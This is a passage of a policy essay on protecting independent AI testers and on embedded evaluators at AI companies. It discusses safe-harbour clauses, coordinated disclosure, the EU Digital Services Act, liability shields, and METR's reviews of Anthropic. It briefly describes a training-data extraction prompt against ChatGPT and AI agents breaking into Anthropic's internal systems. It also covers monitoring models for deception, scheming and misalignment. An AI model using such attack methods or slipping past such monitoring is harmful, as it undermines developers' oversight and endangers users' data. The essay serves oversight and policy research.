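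Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who comply with established best practices, and they want to avoid a "liability gap", in which someone suffers harm and nobody has to pay for it. A tester who leaks customers' conversations should still be liable. The best-practices requirement suits a firm that handles a developer's confidential records. It is less suitable for a lone researcher with an ordinary account, because AI testing has few settled practices and a company could claim that almost any method departs from them.

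The clause also has to list the systems and acts it covers. Security safe harbours mostly concern break-ins, such as getting into another user's account. Longpre and colleagues would extend protection to tests of any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, which is the most important extension for AI. Anthropic, for example, excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its main bug bounty. It invites people to report these problems by email, but doesn't give them a set of rules to follow as it does for people who find security flaws in its servers.

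In return, the model wording requires the tester to stay within the listed systems, avoid disrupting them, report any flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she comes across other people's data, she must stop testing, report it at once and delete her copies.

Small changes in these duties can alter how much protection the clause gives. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a standard clause from a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, requires research to be designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. IBM (2025) sets nearly the same requirement but extends it to harm to IBM. A lawyer could argue that a damaging report about an IBM product harms IBM, although the company probably meant damage to its computers.

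The company gives up most of the claims it could bring against a tester. Longpre and colleagues propose that it treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, drop any claim for bypassing technical protections and waive its terms of service where they conflict with the clause. If someone else sued the tester, the company would also make it known that she had acted in good faith.

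In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved the sole right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, and Anthropic has used the words "final and sole discretion" in its bug bounty terms. Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important thing to change, and they are right. A company is least likely to see good faith in a tester who has just embarrassed it, which is when she needs the protection. Under HackerOne's standard, the company can't decide alone or withdraw protection retroactively, and the two sides should look to best practices if they disagree. But the standard doesn't provide for an arbitrator, so if they interpret best practices differently, they may still end up in court.

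### Accounts, appeals and attackers

A technical safe harbour is harder to run than a legal one because a company has to tell researchers from attackers when both send the same forbidden prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do this.

Under independent pre-review, a university or nonprofit checks researchers' plans and gives approved researchers access through its own account keys. The company can trace any misuse to the institution, which is accountable for it. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's user data. Longpre and colleagues proposed starting with the partners of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing and data with researchers. They admit that the plan could fail if companies chose only a few partners and left out the critical ones.

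A company could also offer researchers a transparent way to appeal a suspension. It would publish its criteria, answer within a set time, give reasons and restore wrongly suspended accounts. It would promise not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests. Longpre and colleagues looked at seven companies and found evidence of an appeals process at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

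One objection is that attackers will claim to be researchers. A legal safe harbour gives them little protection because it covers only people who can later show that they followed the rules, and someone who used a jailbreak to plan a poisoning can't. The objection is stronger for restoring suspended accounts. Suppose 100 researchers and 500 attackers appeal against suspensions, and reviewers accept 90 per cent of the researchers and mistakenly accept 5 per cent of the attackers. They would restore 90 researchers' accounts and 25 attackers', so more than a fifth of the restored accounts would belong to attackers. If universities vouched for researchers in advance and only 0.5 per cent of attackers got past them, two or three attackers would get through.

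Based on these invented numbers, pre-review seems better suited to the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, and appeals to the rest. A suspension also hurts researchers more than attackers. An attacker can open another account under a false name, but a university researcher who does that risks breaking computer-fraud law, so strict enforcement with no appeal may stop more researchers than attackers.

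Both methods cost money. Companies must read applications and reports, many of them of poor quality, and some companies were already behind with applications in 2024. Universities could take over part of the work, and Longpre and colleagues expect them to agree in exchange for wider access. But a university that is held responsible for every misuse of its access keys may become as cautious as the company's lawyers. A fair agreement would hold it responsible for careless checks, but not for every researcher who deceives it.

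### Private notice before publication

In coordinated disclosure, a tester tells the company about a flaw privately, allows time to fix it and then publishes. This is one way to resolve the dilemma over whether to publish a working jailbreak.

In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word forever, eventually printed text it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. They warned that blocking this prompt wouldn't remove the memorised text from the model. A software company can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code, but an AI developer may need to retrain the model, and even retraining may not remove the fault.

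Publishing the details of a flaw early can do more harm in AI than in ordinary software, which is a good reason for flexible deadlines. But the company shouldn't choose the date, because it could keep asking for more time. After 90 days, a tester could publish the failure rate and the kind of harm, such as a chatbot recommending lethal doses. To avoid showing readers how to reproduce the failure, the tester could share the working prompt only with other developers and trusted reviewers until the flaw is fixed.

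Many flaws affect several companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, makes three proposals for handling such flaws. Testers would file standard flaw reports that give the model's version and the steps to reproduce the problem, and would follow shared rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and include legal safe harbours. A central body would pass each report to every company it might concern.

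Without such a body, a researcher with a jailbreak that works on five chatbots has to find five contacts and accept five sets of rules, and one company might publish a fix that reveals the flaw to attackers before the other four have acted. A central store of unrepaired flaws would be a target for thieves, so the body would need to keep as little detail as possible and delete it after repairs.

### What companies promise now

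In 2024, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include academic research on model safety after reading an early draft by Longpre and colleagues, who still found its scope ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection to outside testers.

In January 2026, HackerOne announced a safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers and to support them if someone else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. They also grant testers a limited exemption from their terms of service, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). The safe harbour covers tests for unintended outputs and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

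HackerOne turns on its older security safe harbour by default for new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. A company that has opted in can't turn the protection off without going through HackerOne, which should discourage it from dropping the clause during a dispute. Adopting the clause doesn't change the list of systems the programme covers, so a developer could display the badge while its main chatbot stays off the list. Testers should read the list before relying on the badge.

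Anthropic has a separate programme for flaws in its models' safeguards, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, but testers must apply to join and every participant signs a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI likewise chooses the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work, which for some takes only five to ten hours a year. People who join these programmes get clearer permission, and sometimes better access, but they become contracted evaluators and lose the independent researcher's freedom to choose a subject and publish.

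| Question | Model wording of Longpre and colleagues | HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Anthropic's programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover tests for harmful answers? | Yes | Yes, if the company lists the model | Not in the main bounty; a separate programme takes applicants |
| Who judges good faith? | Not the company alone | Not the company alone | The company, in the main bounty |
| What limits publication? | Usually a 90-day wait | The rules of each programme | Notice to the company for security flaws; a non-disclosure agreement for the separate programme |

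The notice rule comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, updated in February 2025. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic as saying it supports researchers' right to publish and wants "only to coordinate on the timing". That request is reasonable if the company can't use it to postpone publication indefinitely.

### What a company can't promise

A developer that gives up its own claims still can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. In the United States, the Justice Department's 2022 policy of not charging good-faith security research partly addresses this risk. The department defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability", which might include a jailbreak. HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI, and its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the wording "doesn't necessarily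 apply to all AI research". The department can also change the policy without Congress's approval, and the policy doesn't bind state or foreign prosecutors.

Researchers have also sought help from copyright law. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions to the ban on bypassing technical protections. In the round that ended in October 2024, it considered a petition to exempt research into bias and other faults in generative AI. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the Office to extend its existing exemption for security research to AI safety. The Office agreed that the research was important but recommended against the new exemption. It concluded that the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control of their platforms, such as through account bans, and not from the ban on bypassing technical protections.

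This left jailbreakers without the certainty they wanted, but it supports the case for a technical safe harbour, because a copyright exemption wouldn't have restored suspended accounts. The current exemptions run until October 2027, when the next regular decision is due.

Only a law or an official policy can protect some tests. In many countries it is a crime to create sexual images of children, even to test whether an image generator will make them, and no developer can waive that law. In November 2025 the British government proposed to let authorised testers check whether models can produce such images, with conditions on how they handle the material. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, complained that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

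A company can't waive other people's claims either, and a test may reach a supplier's software or a customer's data. Under its bug bounty, GitHub shares the substance of a report with an affected outside company only after that company has promised not to take legal action, and it names the tester only with her written permission. This reduces the risk of a lawsuit but doesn't remove it, because the outside company may discover the test on its own.

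### A hard case: Cathedral and Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Four former members of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company months earlier. The agents used weaknesses in ordinary software from other suppliers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

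Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems and reached some customers' contact details. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, not fully following the bug bounty's rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice for security research.

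Cathedral tested Anthropic's security rather than the behaviour of its models, but Brundage and colleagues include information security in a frontier AI audit. The legal risk is greater than in a chatbot test, because entering a company's salary records without permission is clearly unauthorised access. Cathedral's legal protection therefore depends heavily on what Anthropic had authorised.

The first difficulty is the scope of a safe harbour. Anthropic said that Cathedral spent several days attacking its own software without success, then turned to the suppliers' products. Anthropic could let outsiders test how it uses those products, but it couldn't waive the legal claims of the suppliers or of the employees whose salaries the agents could see. Nobody has publicly named the suppliers, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies had agreed to such tests.

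The next question is how much data Cathedral looked at. Under the wording that Longpre and colleagues suggest, a tester who comes across other people's data must stop and report it. Anthropic's own policy allows only the minimum steps needed to prove that a flaw exists. Cathedral could argue that it had to open a few records to prove that the access was real and serious, but it would have more trouble justifying a search through hundreds. A human tester can stop after the first payslip, but an agent might open many files before anyone notices, so Cathedral's intentions matter less than the limits it had set for its agents.

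Cathedral seems to have a stronger case on private notice. It reported the flaws to Anthropic, which closed the routes and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed repairs. Anthropic's spokesperson said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral's report and that the company cut off access the same day. That reflects well on the monitoring, but it doesn't show whether Cathedral gave proper notice.

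Cathedral also stood to gain commercially, since a break-in at a famous AI company is good advertising. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reported that investors already valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies were paying for its work. A tester shouldn't lose her protection because she has a profit motive, since bug bounties exist to pay people for finding flaws, but the motive is a reason to check her conduct and public claims more carefully.

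Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report for the Washington Post. He said that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His assessment is good evidence that the flaw mattered, but it doesn't show whether Cathedral followed the rules, because a tester can find a serious flaw and still read more than she should.

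Under its own terms, Anthropic would decide whether its critic had acted in good faith. HackerOne's standard wouldn't let Anthropic decide that, but it wouldn't settle the question either. An arbitrator could probably resolve most of the dispute from the agents' logs, which would show every file they opened, and Anthropic's access logs, which would show whether Cathedral's disclosure was complete.

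Future clauses should require anyone who tests with agents to keep full logs, set a limit on how many records the agents may open, and give the logs to a named arbitrator if the company objects. Testers would lose some privacy, but they could prove that they had behaved properly.

### Article 40: a right to data

A safe harbour protects researchers who already have access, while Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets some researchers demand access. The article applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or children's safety, or the measures companies take to reduce those risks.

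Researchers can use two routes, one of which covers data that isn't public. To use it, a researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can keep the data secure. She must also request only the data the project needs and make her results available free of charge. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides whether she qualifies. For many of the largest platforms, that is the Irish regulator. If it approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The company then has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the order, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator decides whether to grant that request. This route opened in October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

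Nonprofit staff also qualify for access to data that anyone can see on the platform, and they don't need a regulator's approval. They apply to the company, which has therefore had more chances to obstruct them. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made the process too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. One breach was that X's terms barred researchers from collecting public data automatically, even when Article 40 entitled them to it. The case took two years, which is too slow for someone who wants to study an election while it is happening.

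A regulator's approval under Article 40 to use one dataset gives a researcher no special protection if she also opens false accounts or sends a chatbot forbidden prompts. A safe harbour, in turn, wouldn't give her access to any internal records. To study how often a chatbot harms its users, she would want both permission to test it and data on what happens in real conversations.

The article also doesn't cover most of the AI systems discussed so far. A model isn't a platform or a search engine if its developer sells it only to other businesses or uses it only internally. The act may cover features inside a designated platform, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the chatbot Grok because X had built it into its service. ChatGPT's status is less clear. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of its search feature in 2025, well above the threshold, but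 a search engine's duties wouldn't necessarily cover a conversation about medicine that involves no search.

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint outside experts to evaluate it, but those experts work for the regulator. The Act gives independent researchers no similar right to pursue their own questions. Lawmakers could extend the procedure in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to the largest AI developers. An independent reviewer would have to judge requests for users' conversations more strictly than requests for public posts, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't post publicly.

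### Liability shields

People sometimes also use "safe harbour" to mean a liability shield, which protects the developer rather than the tester. A developer earns the shield by passing an audit or meeting a standard, and is then harder to sue when its system hurts someone. The shared name is confusing because the two protections can have opposite effects. Protecting testers makes faults more likely to become known, while a liability shield reduces what the company pays for them.

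California's SB 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, is the best-known proposal for AI. In an early version, the state's Attorney General would have approved private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary. It would have given developers an affirmative defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, which can defeat a claim even when the plaintiff proves everything they allege. For example, the family of a patient who died after following a chatbot's advice might have lost their case solely because the chatbot was certified.

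Fathom, a nonprofit that backed the bill, has since promoted similar certifiers to other states under the name "independent verification organisations". Later versions of the idea often give developers weaker legal protection, a rebuttable presumption that they took reasonable care. The patient's family could still win, but they would need strong enough evidence of carelessness to outweigh the certificate.

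Supporters reasonably argue that a legal shield gives developers a reason to invite strict audits. Today, a developer that invites one may just be creating evidence for somebody else's lawsuit, which is what O'Neil's lost clients feared. With a shield, developers also know in advance what counts as careful enough, instead of having a jury decide after an accident.

However, a shield makes a lenient auditor more valuable. Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million a year in claims, and a certificate would defeat 80 per cent of them. The certificate is then worth $80 million a year. If a strict certifier has a 60 per cent chance of approving the model and a lenient one has a 95 per cent chance, choosing the lenient one is worth an extra $28 million a year (0.35 × $80 million), far more than most audits cost. The developer could hire the lenient firm without bribing anyone, and the strict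 one would lose business, as strict car inspectors do.

The shield would also weaken one of the main checks on bad audits. When an injured person sues, her lawyers can demand internal documents and question witnesses, and they may discover that the auditor missed an obvious fault. If the certificate ends the case early, nobody may ever examine the auditor's work.

If a public body assigned the certifier, the developer could not choose its own, and certifiers that had to pay part of the damages for a careless approval would have a reason to be strict. The shield should cover only the risks the auditor tested. A cybersecurity certificate, for example, would be no defence in a poisoning case. A developer that hid evidence from the auditor should lose the shield entirely. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit finding should expire automatically when the facts behind it change. A shield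 based on that finding should expire with it. Otherwise, a developer could have a safe model certified in January, make it unsafe with an update in June, and still use the certificate in court.

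## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

A safe harbour protects an outsider who tests a released product, but it doesn't give her the company's training records or access to models that only its staff use. An embedded evaluator is employed by another organisation but works inside the company, which gives her much of that access. In the medicine example, she could search the same logs as the safety employee and publish what she found. The company couldn't dismiss her for publishing, but it could ask her to leave its offices.

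### Amodei's proposal

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the industry to slow development of its most powerful models. Companies have little reason to slow down if they suspect their rivals are secretly racing ahead, so Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models followed their developers' intentions during and after training. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and he committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its competitors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this passage of the essay and rejects nearly all of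 it.

According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on what such access should involve, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. Each company should invite several organisations and let them disagree in public. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board and have the same access as senior employees who assess the same risks, including private conversations with staff. The company could redact only to protect critical interests, such as security and privacy, and only within a limited time. It couldn't sue an evaluator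 over an unflattering conclusion, nor could the evaluator lose its funding because of one.

Several signatories work for evaluators that hoped to get this access, so they had an interest in generous terms. Their conditions are still a convenient benchmark for what the companies later offered.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to 春夏冬 (2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*), six METR employees could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and they got company computers and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes,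 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

Anthropic's argument for the arrangement resembles Buck's idea of evidence-laundering, in which evaluators study secret material and publish their conclusions. The company also says evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet that standard better than the consultancy Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to bring Claude to large companies, which looks like the kind of commercial tie the open letter would rule out.

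On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four "embedded assessors", each with its own project: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception, manipulation and cheating in its models. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine the four claims about scheming that it had earlier said a developer should be able to make. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run yet of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another test of the company's monitoring.

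Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will share its results mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may be valuable, but it is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to a check on the company.

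| Term | METR at Anthropic | The pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Six from Apollo, plus teams from METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, nearly as much as the company's own risk assessors | Agreed models, records and data for each project; no internal Slack |
| Payment | METR takes no fee but accepts free tokens | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing. Apollo generally charges a market rate |
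| Redaction | Predefined categories under the October announcement; any non-public information in METR's November reports | Intellectual property and other non-public information (Transluce); confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable (Apollo) |
| Right to publish | No company veto over conclusions | Evaluators write their own reports, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
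| Right to end the arrangement | Anthropic can withdraw access, Gyges argues | Fixed terms of six weeks (Transluce) and four months (Apollo); any extension needs OpenAI's agreement |

OpenAI's offer is narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It gets a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. It can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to screen anyone who handles its secrets, but if OpenAI rejected a well-known critic, outsiders would want to know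 which of the three grounds it had used.

Transluce may study the internal-only model but not publish anything about it. This restriction is odd because OpenAI says an internal-only model was behind much of the Hugging Face breach. Under these terms, an evaluator who had found the danger beforehand could have told OpenAI but not the public. However, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes over access and redactions to that committee. Unlike the public, the committee can compare the full report with the published version.

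### Talking to employees

Interviews should be an embedded evaluator's main advantage over one who only gets files, since some decisions leave no written record. OpenAI's terms are strictest on interviews, however. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

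Suppose an engineer who isn't on the approved list knows that a manager ignored an alarm from the monitoring system. She goes to Apollo because she doesn't trust her managers, but Apollo has to tell the company that she wants to talk. OpenAI had dismissed METR's main contact weeks before it announced the pilots, so she might well decide to keep quiet. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That helps when the evaluator already knows whom to ask, but much less when an employee wants to raise something the evaluator has never heard of.

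Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information from employees, which would include what they say in approved conversations, unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is sensible because an engineer can misremember or repeat gossip, and the company can later be held to a formal statement. However, it gives OpenAI the most control over facts that are known only from employees' memories. If Apollo's only evidence that a manager had ignored an alarm was an employee's account, and OpenAI wouldn't attest to it, Apollo could report only that the company had declined to confirm something about its response to alarms.

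OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Short pilots are a reasonable way to test the security arrangements, and OpenAI ran them voluntarily. But they are a poor basis for judging whether the company is safe, and Apollo's complaint that its pilot had been narrowed suggests that even the limited terms were open to dispute.

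### METR's assessment of the speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first substantial public result of this kind of work. It assessed how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the increase came from AI that helps to build AI. If AI accelerates its own development, people may have less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour. Outsiders can't measure this effect well because most of the evidence is internal.

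Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR kept the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free tokens, most of which it used for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the team saw employee surveys and results for unreleased models, but didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

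METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

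| Way of measuring | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |
| Growth in Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The bottom row doesn't fit the headline well. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the second explanation is right, the lower figure understates real progress. It isn't clear which is right, and the difference between 1.4 and 2 matters a good deal to anyone planning safety work around the figure.

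METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the rate has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's contribution. METR called its guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. Lorica writes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

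#### The missing evidence

Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason here than it would be in most audits. If the worry is that AI development is already too fast, publishing one company's methods for speeding it up would make the problem worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell how much each motive influenced what was removed.

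METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures help keep redactions from misleading readers. Suppose an evaluator has six alarming pieces of evidence and four reassuring ones, and the company removes five of the alarming ones. The remaining evidence would look mostly reassuring, but readers who knew that five important items were missing would at least know it was incomplete. However, METR also wrote that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public has to rely on METR's judgment on those points.

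Six weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR employee in a personal capacity, had argued against this sort of reliance. It said that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators' honesty but not their judgment on hard scientific questions. Published evidence lets rival companies learn from one another's safety work and brings in scientists who don't profit from faster development. It also lets readers tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepted that some redaction was unavoidable. She thought METR had come fairly close to the ideal in its report on the Hugging Face breach, although it published neither its prompts nor its code. The Anthropic assessment was much further from that ideal.

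#### Which redaction terms applied

Anthropic's October announcement described redactions limited to narrow, predefined categories. According to METR's November report, however, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The same rule applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion report published the same day.

The November reports probably reflect terms that METR agreed before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, since METR began the work on 12 August and about nine of its eleven weeks had passed by the announcement. The narrower categories would then apply to work that starts under the October arrangement. Either way, the November reports are evidence of what happens under the broad right. The redaction notice at the top of METR's next report will show whether the promise has taken effect. Much will also depend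 on how Anthropic defines the categories, since "information that could accelerate competitors" might be a single category and still cover nearly everything METR removed in November.

### What Anthropic said in public and in private

The best example of what access revealed is Anthropic's estimate of its AI speed-up. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) summarizes METR's account of the difference. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two"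 would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was not false, since its best estimate was below 2, and a company that suspects its estimate is too high has some reason to lean towards the lower side. But a reader of the statement might have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have guessed that the estimate was 1.97 or that the company thought it might already have passed 2. The measurement was too uncertain for an estimate of 1.97 to show whether the true value was above or below 2.

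The line mattered because an early warning threshold is useful only if the company admits in time that it is near it. In the companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Nobody with access only to the public report could have found this discrepancy. An employee could have, but would have needed permission to publish it or the courage to leak it. METR published it under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and Anthropic, to its credit, allowed it to be published. The episode therefore shows what an embedded evaluator can publish with the company's consent, but not what would have happened if Anthropic had refused.

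### The October review of misalignment

Two weeks earlier, on 20 October, METR had published a review of another section of Anthropic's risk report, "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". A misaligned model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from such models was low.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and it called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

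METR agreed that the risk was low, but the more important half of its finding is that this conclusion depended on the models' limited capability in July. If models improve at twice the earlier rate, the conclusion may need to be checked again within months, whereas one based on strong monitoring might hold for longer.

Here too, access made METR's view less favorable. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this without publishing the examples. Even this modest disclosure was useful, because someone who had read only Anthropic's account would have trusted its monitoring too much.

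### Friendship, numbers and the right to stay

Gyges published the essay on METR in September, a month before Anthropic's announcement, and thinks the arrangement can't work. The most serious charge is that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants. Gyges also tries to trace some of METR's money through other funders to investors in Anthropic, but admits that nobody can prove a tacit understanding about the grant in question.

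Evaluators can be influenced without being bribed, through what is often called cultural capture. An evaluator who eats lunch with the safety team for months learns how hard its members work and which problems worry them, and she starts to share their sense of which flaws are serious and which are minor. She may not notice the change, and a declaration of financial interests won't reveal it. Embedding evaluators in the company's office makes cultural capture more likely. The field is also small enough that many of the people qualified to evaluate a frontier developer have friends at one.

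Gyges goes much too far in calling Amodei's comparison with banking regulators a malicious lie. The essay offers no evidence about what Amodei believed, and its inferences about motive add little to the stronger point that METR isn't a regulator.

The obvious reply to the charge of friendship is that METR has published criticism. Besides the October and November criticisms, METR objected in its May 2026 review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. It also wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the company's original report. It agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

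In four of these reviews during 2026, however, one on sabotage, two on automated research and one on misalignment, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence but accepted its conclusion. We would expect this if the risks were low and Anthropic's reports were badly argued. We would also expect it if METR's staff felt free to criticise their friends' reasoning but found it hard to tell them that their product was dangerous. We can't tell from the reviews which explanation is right. A second team with the same access and no social ties to the company could find out, if it wrote down its conclusion before seeing METR's. This is partly why the open letter calls for several evaluators at each company.

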